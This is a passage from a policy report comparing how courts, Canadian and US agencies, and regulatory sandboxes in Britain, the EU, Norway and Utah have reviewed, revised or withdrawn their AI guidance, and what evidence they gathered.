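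The court tries to keep its practice note from going out of date by putting less in it. According to the note, constantly updating all the relevant information would not be practical, so the court lists resources for lawyers and others on a separate page. The court should then not have to amend the note whenever a product changes its name. But changes to a resource page may be harder to trace than a dated amendment to a practice note.

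Irish courts have not yet revised their directions on AI. The Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions issued on the Responsible Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* announced matching directions for the High Court and the Court of Appeal, in force from 1 September 2026. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI*, the High Court's version applies to all documents and everyone involved in civil cases. It requires a person to verify AI-generated material, including images and recordings offered as evidence. People must disclose their use of AI if the court directs them to. A breach can lead to a costs order or the loss of a claim, and a lawyer may be referred to the profession's regulator.

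Ireland and Victoria do not accept a check by another AI tool as sufficient. New South Wales introduced a similar rule in 2024 and softened it ten weeks later, after hearing from lawyers. Victoria's note makes an exception for people who consult original sources stored inside an AI product. This may address the same practical problem, since some legal research services now combine real judgments with an AI assistant. New South Wales described its change only as a clarification and published no explanation, so drafters elsewhere cannot tell whether lawyers had found a fault in the strict rule or simply disliked it.

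### What the courts have measured

Courts have listed a consultation and a law reform report among their published reasons for revising their guidance, and one update in England came with a new product. None of these courts attributed a change to a measured rise or fall in errors. Scandals seem to have affected the texts less than expected. In New South Wales, the growing number of fabricated citations strengthened Bell's case for leaving the rules unchanged.

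The Victorian census counted readers, which is useful for deciding how to publicise a document but does not measure the accuracy of what those readers filed. South Australia's chief justice released a survey in May 2025 asking lawyers how they used generative AI, and the state's courts had guidelines in place by June 2026. The survey could serve as a baseline for measuring changes in use if it were repeated, but it would not count errors.

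The Federal Court's practice note goes furthest, because it states that the disclosures it requires will give the court information for reviewing the note. This resembles the reporting step of the cycle, but the note sets no date for a review, and somebody will have to collect the disclosures from individual affidavits and reports. The disclosures will show how witnesses and experts use AI, but people who break the rules are the least likely to disclose what they did. To learn whether disclosure helps, the court would also have to record how often judges found a problem with the evidence, including evidence submitted without a disclosure.

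The other Australian practice notes also lack fixed review dates. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026), which introduced a direction that May, said only that the court would adapt it over time. Such a promise can still lead to a review, as in New South Wales, which opened one within ten months of its note taking effect. But that review has no deadline and could stay open for months without a result. For the law of evidence, the Victorian Law Reform Commission proposed a firmer arrangement, with a court-led group of experts reporting to the chief justice every year. A similar yearly report on practice notes would give the courts a regular occasion to ask for figures.

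From 3 February 2025 to 14 May 2026, the Supreme Court of New South Wales banned the use of AI to write witness statements and required people who used it in submissions to verify their citations, while the Supreme Court of Victoria mostly encouraged people to be careful. The states have similar legal systems, so comparing a random sample of submissions from each could have shown whether the stricter citation rule was associated with fewer false citations. Victoria's practice note does not mention such a comparison, and Bell's review notice asked lawyers for comments but did not ask the courts for data.

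The comparison would be imperfect because the states may differ in their mix of cases and litigants. It would also be expensive because measuring rare errors requires very large samples. But it wouldn't require a new experiment, since the two courts should still have the filings from those fifteen months. Software can now do much of the first check on whether the cited cases exist.

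## How agencies have revised and withdrawn their AI guidance

Agencies are better placed than courts to learn from their own guidance. They employ permanent policy staff, they can ask for reports from the bodies they supervise, and some write review dates into their documents. But they also answer to governments that change, so a revision may reflect a new government's priorities rather than anything the agency learned.

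Learning is a change that cites evidence about how the earlier version worked. Drift occurs when an agency leaves its guidance unchanged while the technology and its uses change. Reversal is a change that follows an election and carries out the new government's preferences. These categories can overlap, because a new government may fix a fault that people had complained about for years.

### Canada's scheduled reviews

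Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. These include decisions about work permits, benefits and, since 2023, government jobs. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that manages the public service, issued the directive in 2019. Departments must obey it, which makes it stricter than most soft law, but the Board can rewrite it without Parliament's approval.

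Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that sorts systems into four impact levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, the tool reduces the system's risk score by 15%.

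Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a human had to make the final decision when a system was rated Level III ("high impact") but not when it was rated Level II. A system with a risk score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, would be at Level III. With 62 safeguard points, its score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which would put it at Level II. A few answers on the questionnaire, which the department fills in itself, can therefore determine whether an official must make the final decision.

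The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has reviewed the Directive on Automated Decision-Making four times. The table draws on the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

| Review | Main concerns | Result | Date of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Unclear requirements, weak transparency and quality checks | Clearer wording and stronger checks | 1 April 2021 |
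| 2021–22 | Departments needed help interpreting the text | Guidelines on interpretation | No new text |
| 2022–23 | No protection for federal employees, no definition of a "meaningful explanation", no deadline for publishing assessments | Wider scope, criteria for explanations, publication before launch | 25 April 2023 |
| 2024–25 | Doubts about compliance, gaps in protecting human rights and disabled people | More senior accountability, more testing and monitoring, a longer questionnaire | 24 June 2025 |

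The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) still contained the original promise of a review every six months. On that schedule, the seventh review would have been due in October 2022, when the secretariat was working on its third. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff consultation paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, explains why the schedule failed. The first set of amendments took more than 18 months to finalise, and by then the government's use of AI had changed significantly. Six months was also too short for departments to use the directive enough to expose its faults. Constant change made the rules less predictable, and the small team in charge was nearly always in "review mode", which left less time to help departments comply.

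The 2023 amendments extended the interval to two years and let the government's chief information officer ask for an earlier review. This mostly formalized existing practice, since the three amended versions appeared 24, 25 and 26 months after their predecessors. The secretariat kept to that pace through a change of prime minister in 2025.

The third review also contains the best evidence of learning. The old text covered any system used to "recommend or make" a decision. According to Bitar and colleagues, the word "recommend" had confused departments, some of which concluded that the directive did not cover software with a smaller role, such as reading a client's documents or producing a score. The secretariat had meant to include such software. The 2023 text covers any system that makes a decision "or a related assessment about a client". The review also responded to press reports that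 the government had used automated tools to shortlist candidates for executive jobs. The directive did not cover this use because it excluded internal services. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) extended the directive to hiring, performance management and security screening.

Both times, the secretariat found a specific fault and changed the relevant wording, much as the EU's reviewers did with environmental assessments. But the evidence concerned what the directive covered and how officials read it, so it did not show whether the directive had made decisions more accurate or fair. The fourth review proposed that departments record clients' complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the software, and use the findings to correct problems. These records could give a fifth review evidence closer to the directive's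 actual results.

Scheduled reviews can also miss a sudden change. The secretariat finished consulting on the third review in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the text published the following April has no provision specific to generative AI. The secretariat covered generative AI in a separate, softer guide, published in September 2023. It revised the guide in February 2024 after hearing from academics, unions, industry and federal institutions. The revision came within six months, an interval that had proved impossible for the directive.

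### Whether departments completed their assessments

Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a *Globe and Mail* report that only one assessment had been published, by the Treasury Board itself, and that the Department of National Defence had failed to do one. By the third review, the total was five. Bitar and colleagues suggest innocent explanations: the directive covered only systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had taken up staff time, and some departments may not have known about it. The secretariat had not disciplined anyone, although the rules on compliance allow financial penalties in severe cases.

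*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the total had reached 22 by August 2024, with nearly half from the immigration department. That department told Parliament in December 2023 that nobody had found it in breach, and that it had a perfect score on the relevant questions in the government's own management review (IRCC, *CIMM*, 2023). But one department's good record is weak evidence about the others, and a management score does not measure the quality of an assessment.

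No list exists of every system within the directive's scope, so the number of missing assessments is unknown. The nearest thing is the federal AI Register, released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 of its systems, from 42 institutions, and found that only 39% were in production and 86% were for internal use. About 57 were not internal, and some of those are chatbots that make no decisions. Internal systems can also fall under the directive if they affect an employee's rights. So 22 assessments could mean fairly good compliance or a large gap.

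The register is also a poor check on departments because officials built the first version partly from the published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to Parliament. A system that a department never disclosed anywhere would probably be missing from both the register and the assessments. Das and colleagues make the broader criticism that the entries describe the technology and its efficiency but seldom explain how staff are trained or when they may overrule it. They warn that such registers could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise".

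The published assessments have nonetheless helped some outsiders. Kaye spoke to William Tao, an immigration lawyer who had criticised the process. He was surprised to find a detailed analysis attached to the assessment of a tool that sorts work-permit applications. The analysis helped him and other lawyers learn that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Lawyers had previously asked for similar documents with little success.

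The fourth review aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary confirming that a system met the requirements, and send it to the secretariat before launch. The secretariat would publish a yearly overview. The questionnaire's instructions, updated in May 2026, refer to a reporting duty under the same clause number, so some form of the proposal seems to have survived. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying an American risk standard in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. The register should become more useful for checking compliance, since the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) promised public consultations in 2026, followed by an improved version that institutions would update regularly.

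### What the FDA learned from its software pilot

The FDA ran a more deliberate experiment. It usually reviews each medical device before sale, and often again after a significant change, which suits a metal implant better than software whose makers update it every few weeks. In 2017 the agency launched a "precertification" pilot, in which it would first appraise the company. A firm with a good record of building and monitoring software could then sell products after a lighter review, or in some cases none, and would report on how they performed in use.

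Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. The FDA planned to apply the new approach to products it had already reviewed and compare the conclusions, and to try it on new products alongside an ordinary review. The plan was closer to a controlled comparison than anything the courts have attempted with their AI guidance.

US law constrained the pilot because it requires the FDA to decide whether a particular device is safe and effective, and a company's general excellence cannot replace that decision. The agency had to use an existing route for novel devices of low or moderate risk, which limited the products the pilot could include. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach was hard to carry out under existing law and that a new framework would need legislation.

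The FDA's precertification pilot is a good example of an agency learning, though it learned mostly about its own powers. The pilot was an inefficient way to do so, since one expert had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the legal authority, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. Five years of work also did not produce a clear request to Congress. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* criticizes the FDA's report on the pilot for calling for a "flexible, risk-based approach" without describing the framework that would provide it.

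Three months later, in December 2022, Congress addressed a narrower problem. A company that retrains its AI system on new data may change it often, and could previously have needed a new FDA submission for each significant change. Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the company must list the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their risks. For example, a maker of software that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and commit to releasing the update only if accuracy stays above a set figure. If the update passes that test, the company needs no new submission.

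The FDA had suggested this idea in a 2019 discussion paper. It published draft guidance in April 2023, a final version in December 2024 and a reissued one in August 2025. The draft covered machine learning, while the final version covers AI-enabled software more generally. Congress supplied the binding authority, and the agency filled in the details with documents it could revise. Precertification failed partly because the agency tried to proceed without such authority from Congress.

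### A revision with political support

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software is harder to classify. This software gives doctors and nurses suggestions about individual patients, such as a likely diagnosis. In December 2016, Congress exempted it from regulation as a medical device if it met four criteria. One, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), excludes software that analyses medical images or certain signals from the exemption. Another requires that health professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software.

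The FDA did not publish a final interpretation until September 2022. Under it, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, thought the agency had added conditions that were not in the statute.

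The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the new version eases enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, and links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. Commissioner Marty Makary said that this document and a companion on wellness products would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also call it unusual for the FDA to make more than minor changes without seeking public comment. The agency's regulation allows this when it considers a comment period unfeasible or inappropriate.

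The next day the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) described the week's activity as a "significant shift", while Cooley called the decision-support changes incremental.

This revision was partly a case of learning, because critics had identified a possible misreading of the statute, and an agency should correct any misreading it finds. But the declared aim was deregulation, and the change came a year into a new presidency. In 2022 the FDA worried that doctors might scrutinise a single answer less carefully than several. Researchers could test that by giving doctors the same cases in both formats, with some wrong recommendations included, and counting how many errors they catch in each. A comment period would have let people submit such results or ask for them.

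### Guidance that changed with the president

The employment case is a clearer reversal. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, published a document in May 2022 on AI hiring tools and disabled applicants. In May 2023 it published another on tools that disproportionately exclude people of a particular race or sex. In the second document, the agency told employers that they could be liable even if an outside vendor had built the tool, and explained a rough check called the four-fifths rule. If software advances 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, which is below four-fifths, so the employer should look more closely.

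Both documents disappeared from the commission's website in late January 2025, days after President Trump took office and revoked the previous president's order on AI. The commission did not publish an evaluation of how employers had used them or replace the documents with new AI guidance. The law they explained did not change, so employers could still be sued. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disproportionate effects, but in May a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 pursue a nationwide collective claim that Workday's screening software had disadvantaged them.

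The commission's 2024 guidance on workplace harassment lasted longer than its AI documents because the commissioners had adopted it by a vote. The acting chair, Andrea Lucas, opposed parts of it but could not withdraw it alone, and the commission did not have enough members to vote until October 2025. It rescinded the guidance in January 2026, a year after the AI documents were removed. Staff had issued those documents as technical assistance, without a vote, so removing them did not require one.

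In March 2024, the White House budget office issued a memorandum telling federal agencies to adopt safeguards by December for AI that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it. A companion memorandum that autumn covered buying AI. The new administration replaced both on 3 April 2025, 73 days after the inauguration.

The new guidance emphasized adopting AI faster but kept much of the 2024 system. Agencies kept their chief AI officers and public inventories of AI uses. They still had to test risky systems before launch, assess their impact and provide human oversight, though a single category of "high-impact" AI replaced the two earlier ones. The guidance dropped requirements to assess effects on equity and to let people opt out where practicable. It gave agencies until April 2026 to put the remaining safeguards in place, about sixteen months after the original deadline of December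 2024. In December 2025 the office added a memorandum on political neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, and told them to update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

Both administrations kept some parts of the guidance, so officials with opposite politics evidently found those parts useful or at least tolerable. Congress also passed a law in 2020 that requires the budget office to issue AI guidance and update it every two years, so a president can rewrite that guidance but cannot simply abandon it. By contrast, no statute required the EEOC to explain how discrimination law applies to hiring software.

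### Binding rules change too

Defenders of soft law can reply that elections also overturn binding rules, only more slowly. US regulators, for example, adopted, repealed and restored rules on internet traffic as the presidency changed hands. Research on how often agencies amend ordinary regulations also supports the defenders. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2017) found that the Environmental Protection Agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Federal Communications Commission had made 462 revisions to 183 original rules, or about two and a half each. The agencies made many of these revisions without a formal order to review old rules, often because the people and companies affected had pressed for a change.

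This weakens the argument that AI needs soft law because formal rules rarely change. Canada's directive, which has a review clause and no notice-and-comment procedure, has been amended three times in six years, a similar pace to the formal rules in the study. But the study counts revisions, and a revision made at an industry's request may reflect a real fault in the rule or only the industry's influence. The study also covers agencies that many experienced companies watch. An AI rule that mainly protects job applicants or patients might attract fewer requests for improvement and more for exemptions.

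One clear benefit of slowness is that it forces a government to give reasons. In 1977 the US transport department required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in 1981, and insurers sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it doubted the seat belts but had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The new administration could change the policy, but it had to address the evidence first. The EEOC went through no comparable process when it took down two web pages.

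A formal procedure can require a government to explain its decisions without ensuring that it learns from their results. The European Parliament and the Council both had to approve the Digital Omnibus, and they did so in June 2026, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The duties they postponed had not yet produced any results to examine.

Formal procedure can also make a bad rule hard to change, or discourage an agency from writing one at all. But informal guidance can become outdated too. The FDA's 1987 software policy went unrevised for 18 years even though it was only a draft. A less burdensome remedy for guidance would be to require an agency to publish its reasons, and any evidence, whenever it withdraws or substantially rewrites a document. President Trump took a step in this direction in 2019 by ordering agencies to list all their guidance online and let the public petition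 for changes. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office.

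## Whether regulatory sandboxes teach regulators

The FDA's precertification pilot taught the agency mostly about the limits of its own powers. In a regulatory sandbox, officials repeat that kind of trial with successive groups of companies, and each round should teach them more about the products and how their own rules work. Governments often cite this learning as a reason to open a sandbox, but researchers have mostly measured what the companies gain.

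### From application to exit report

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator, took its first sandbox applications in 2016. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, describes four steps.

1. A firm applies. The FCA looks for a well-developed testing plan with clear criteria for success, and for safeguards that protect customers.
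2. The FCA selects firms that offer a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and need the regulator's help. Firms of any age or size can apply.
3. A case officer helps each firm design its test and complete the paperwork for authorisation. The firm then sells to a limited group of customers for six months and reports regularly to the FCA.
4. The firm submits a final report and leaves. It can then apply for permanent authorisation.

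One participant offered interest-free advances on wages. Before a firm offers such a product to everyone, the FCA could learn from a trial how many customers fall behind and whether they understood the terms. Customers in the trial carry some of the risk, because the FCA does not insure them against losses.

Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act work similarly but require more paperwork. The developer and the national authority agree on a sandbox plan. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, the European Commission's draft rules require the plan to set out objectives, a timetable, methods and safeguards. An exit report records the completed trial, and the developer can use the documentation to show that its system complies with the Act. The authority may not fine a developer who follows its guidance in good faith, but the developer must still compensate anyone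 the system harms.

An official who sees a participant misread a rule can explain the rule on the spot. To help anyone else, the agency has to publish guidance or ask for a change in the law, and neither happens automatically. Under the AI Act, national authorities must report every year to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, on best practices, incidents and lessons learned, partly so that the EU can revise its rules. Utah plans to act more gradually. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes "observe and learn" as the default in his slides. If that is not enough, the office considers clarifying existing law, and it proposes legislation only once it understands the issues well.

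This resembles the experimentalist cycle, but sandboxes allow only weak comparisons between participants. They usually test different products, so an agency that has supervised one mental health chatbot and one dental tool learns something about each but has no similar product to compare either with.

### What participants gain

The FCA received 375 applications for its first five intakes, from 2016 to 2019, and accepted 118. Cornelli and colleagues looked up the accepted firms in PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals. After they removed firms with missing data and those belonging to large groups such as HSBC, 56 remained.

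The FCA admitted the firms in batches, so the economists could compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later, all of which the FCA had accepted. In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%.

Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 participants with 158 firms that had never entered the sandbox, drawn from a random sample of about 1,400. They matched the firms on age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's sex. This method also gave an increase of about 15%. Three-quarters of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the others. Sandbox entry was also associated with more patents.

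The 15% figure is less reliable than the rise in the chance of raising money. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the amount. The size of the estimate therefore depends on the unit of money. If a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, this measure rises by 0.7 when amounts are in millions of dollars and by 13.8 when they are in dollars. They report that their findings hold under other ways of handling the zeros, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

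Selection is another difficulty. The FCA chose these firms because they looked promising, and it does not publish the names of rejected firms, so outsiders cannot compare the last firm admitted with the first one refused. Cornelli and colleagues warn that entry is not random. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports a simpler comparison, in which firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much fintech investment as their peers. The two studies may not measure the same thing, but the gap between their results is large enough to suggest that much of the raw difference comes from the FCA's choice of firms.

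Firms probably raised more money after admission because investors knew more about them. The effect was larger for small and young firms, and for investors who were foreign or had not backed the firm before. It was smaller where the chief executive already knew financial law, which suggests that the case officers' advice also helped. Cornelli and colleagues cannot rule out that investors instead treat admission as a stamp of approval.

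Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, used data from the same sandbox and found evidence that it also benefited people or firms beyond the participants (positive externalities). They studied the effect on the industry and did not set out to measure whether the FCA regulates it any better.

Cornelli and colleagues suggest that regulators could use what they see in a sandbox to adapt their rules quickly. But they measured funding, survival and patents, so their results cannot show whether the sandbox led the FCA to change any rule.

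### What the evidence leaves out

*Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a review of the first ten years by Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, accepts that participants benefit. Its main argument is that the evidence does not show how sandboxes have affected regulation as a whole, or whether the resulting products benefit anyone except the firms that make them. Even the FCA's 2017 assessment of its own sandbox listed mostly benefits to firms, such as faster launches and easier access to finance, though it also credited the sandbox with building consumer safeguards into new products.

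Allen doubts that regulators learn much from sandboxes, because firms choose whether to apply. A company that designed its product to comply with existing law does not need a sandbox, and a company that thinks the law does not apply to it will not ask for one. Regulators therefore see neither kind of company there, although both may sell widely to the public. Regulators then choose among the applicants, often without established criteria.

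Allen also expects the relationship between regulators and firms to distort what officials learn. Regulators who get most of their information from an industry may adopt its views, which Allen calls "cognitive capture". The risk is greater when an agency has picked a firm, helped it for months and become partly responsible for its success. The agency may then start promoting the firm and hesitate to share bad news with regulators elsewhere.

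Douglas Sarro's study of Canadian securities regulators, which Allen cites, gives some support to these fears. The regulators used sandbox terms to oversee cryptocurrency trading platforms, and kept using them long after the firms had nominally left the sandbox. They tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after it had done enough harm to attract public attention. The temporary terms had in effect become the rules, as the FDA's draft software policy did in the 1990s.

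Sandboxes are also expensive. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on financial inclusion found that almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources needed. Officials didn't need a live test to settle most of the regulatory questions that came up. Allen concludes that much of the learning probably happens in "innovation hubs", offices that advise firms without relaxing any rules for them.

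Part of Allen's case against AI sandboxes is out of date. Allen cites errors from 2024, such as a model miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to show that generative AI might not be worth accommodating. Allen's argument about what regulators can learn does not depend on those examples, and it becomes more urgent as the products improve.

### The supporters' replies

Supporters mostly reply that the alternative is worse. Wolf-Georg Ringe, a law professor whom Allen quotes, warned in 2023 that the AI Act would be hard to overhaul once passed. He argued that officials can adjust a sandbox quickly, find risks under controlled conditions and work with companies on better rules. The Regulatory Review reports a related argument that regulators who watch real systems in operation can see where risks arise and set requirements to match. *Designing Effective Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), from the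 data policy think tank CIPL, recommends using sandboxes well beyond AI as a practical way to test new approaches.

These replies do not answer Allen's point that firms select themselves into sandboxes, but how much that matters depends on what the regulator wants to learn. One unusual firm is enough to show that a rule is ambiguous or impossible to follow. Canada's Treasury Board did not need a representative sample to find that some departments had misread its directive on automated decisions. But estimating how often a kind of product harms people does require one, and a handful of applicants under close supervision will almost certainly behave better than the market. Seeing no harm in a sandbox is therefore the wrong kind of evidence for relaxing a rule for everyone.

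Supporters can also fairly argue that some remedies require few resources. An agency can publish its selection criteria, invite consumer groups and independent researchers to examine the tests, and release the exit reports, including those of firms that failed. Allen agrees that careful design can reduce some of the problems but wants governments to ask first whether they need a sandbox at all.

### The EU's duty to open a sandbox

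The EU has made that choice for its members, though a state can share a sandbox with others instead of running its own. The Digital Omnibus, which also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to Lewis Silkin.

Few governments were ready for the original deadline. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count by the law professor Deirdre Ahern. Only Spain had a sandbox in operation, five states were setting one up, four had said they meant to, and 16 had not communicated any plans. These figures leave one of the 27 member states unaccounted for. The Regulatory Review still counted one operating sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators agreed to the delay. Definitions vary (the Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's sandbox as operational a year earlier),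 but on either count the great majority of states had no sandbox running three months before the original deadline.

The states also lacked instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 58*, the Act requires the Commission to prevent fragmentation by adopting common rules on who may enter a sandbox, how authorities monitor a trial and how it ends. The Commission published a draft only in December 2025, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, was still commenting on it in March 2026 (EDPS, 2026). In the meantime, governments had to design sandboxes and recruit staff on their own.

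Marcelin warns that uneven sandboxes could tempt developers to pick the most lenient one. National authorities have different budgets and staff, and a developer can use the documents from a sandbox trial to show compliance with a law that applies across the EU. An authority that wanted to attract companies could not formally waive the Act's requirements, but it could give undemanding guidance, and a developer who follows that guidance in good faith is safe from fines. The common rules on admission, supervision and exit should limit this, though they can hardly standardise how demanding each official is.

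Nobody has yet seen such a race, because it would require at least two open sandboxes. The amended Act could change the incentives again by letting the AI Office run its own sandbox at EU level. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the office must give smaller companies priority. A developer who can apply to the EU sandbox has less reason to look for a lenient national authority, unless the AI Office turns out to be stricter.

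Governments have chosen soft law for fields without EU sandbox legislation. On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that member states had agreed a recommendation on common principles, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation calls for procedures to stop trials that fail or could cause harm, and includes guidance on collecting and analysing results and on evaluating the sandboxes themselves. The Commission had proposed it in September. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, relays the reasoning that sandboxes show authorities how rules may need review. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If governments follow the advice on results, researchers could eventually compare sandboxes across countries,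 which they can hardly do now. But the recommendation is not binding, and governments have little reason to publish the finding that a sandbox taught them nothing.

### Published lessons in Spain and Norway

Spain gives the clearest European example of a trial that led to guidance on AI. Its sandbox opened in 2025 and admitted 12 high-risk systems. By that December, its AI supervisor, AESIA, had published guidelines on complying with the Act, which Marcelin says early experience in the sandbox made possible. Any company in Spain could use the guidelines, so the lessons reached firms outside the trial.

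Marcelin does not link any passage to what happened in a specific test, so readers cannot trace any finding from the trials to a changed rule. The guidelines also explain duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so nobody will know whether the advice is right until companies have to meet those duties and authorities start to enforce them.

Norway's data protection authority has published more of its reasoning. It runs a sandbox for AI projects that use personal data and releases an exit report on each. One report concerned NAV, the national labour and welfare agency, which wanted to predict whose sick leave would be long so that staff could decide whom to call to a follow-up meeting. The sandbox team concluded that NAV could lawfully use such a system to support its staff, but was much less sure that the law allowed NAV to train it on the records of people previously on sick leave.

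That lesson is specific, and other public bodies with large archives could apply it to themselves. One participant was enough to reveal it, since the doubt about what the statute allowed would be the same whether or not NAV was typical. But the authority could not remove that doubt by rewriting its own guidance, because guidance cannot change the statute. Only legislators could settle it, and the exit report alone does not show that anyone did.

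### Utah's mental health law

Utah's programme has the best claim to have changed a law. The state's AI office opened in May 2024 and runs the sandbox as part of a "Learning Laboratory", which also studies chosen subjects, starting with mental health. For that subject, the office signed a sandbox agreement with ElizaChat, whose app schools can offer to teenagers, went on a listening tour, and set up panels and focus groups.

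A statute followed in March 2025. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) restricts what suppliers of mental health chatbots may do with users' personal information and requires certain disclosures to users. Suppliers who adopt and follow a suitable written policy gain a presumption in their favour, which an opponent must rebut with evidence. Utah Policy's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announces best practices from groundbreaking study* calls it the first bill to emerge from the laboratory's work on mental health. The office also published good practice advice for mental health providers.

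The law is clearly connected to the office, but not clearly to a supervised trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in *Policy Work* that its research and stakeholder engagement helped inform the law. It does not credit ElizaChat's trial there, and the trial could have supplied only a few months of evidence, since the office had existed for just ten months when the bill became law. No provision of the statute can be traced to a result from the sandbox agreement. Listening to professionals and convening focus groups is the work of an innovation hub, which does not need to relax any rules. Utah's best example of learning therefore fits Allen's account rather well.

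### Letting AI prescribe in stages

The state's newer agreements cover decisions that only licensed professionals could previously make. The office signed one with Dentacor, a dental company, in 2025, and another in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Doctronic agreement lasts 12 months. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a renewal costs the patient $4, and if the system approves the renewal, the prescription goes straight to the pharmacy.

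On 5 October 2026 Utah started a pilot that goes further by letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). In both pilots, doctors check less as the number of prescriptions grows.

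| | Renewals (Doctronic) | New acne prescriptions (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Next | No intermediate stage | A physician reviews decisions afterwards, up to the 500th |
| After that | Reviewers check a random sample of about 10% | A physician checks a weekly sample |

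This design should produce better evidence than most sandboxes because the doctors' checks let the state estimate an error rate. The early stages are small, however. If doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. That may be reassuring enough for a mild skin cream, but less so for some heart disease or depression medicines.

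Sampling can also miss rare mistakes. Suppose the renewal system handles 10,000 prescriptions after its first stage and gets ten badly wrong. A random 10% sample has about a one-in-three chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%) of containing none of the ten. The reviewing doctors could also miss errors in the sample because they trust the system too much (automation bias). The state could measure how often this happens by adding deliberately wrong prescriptions to those they review.

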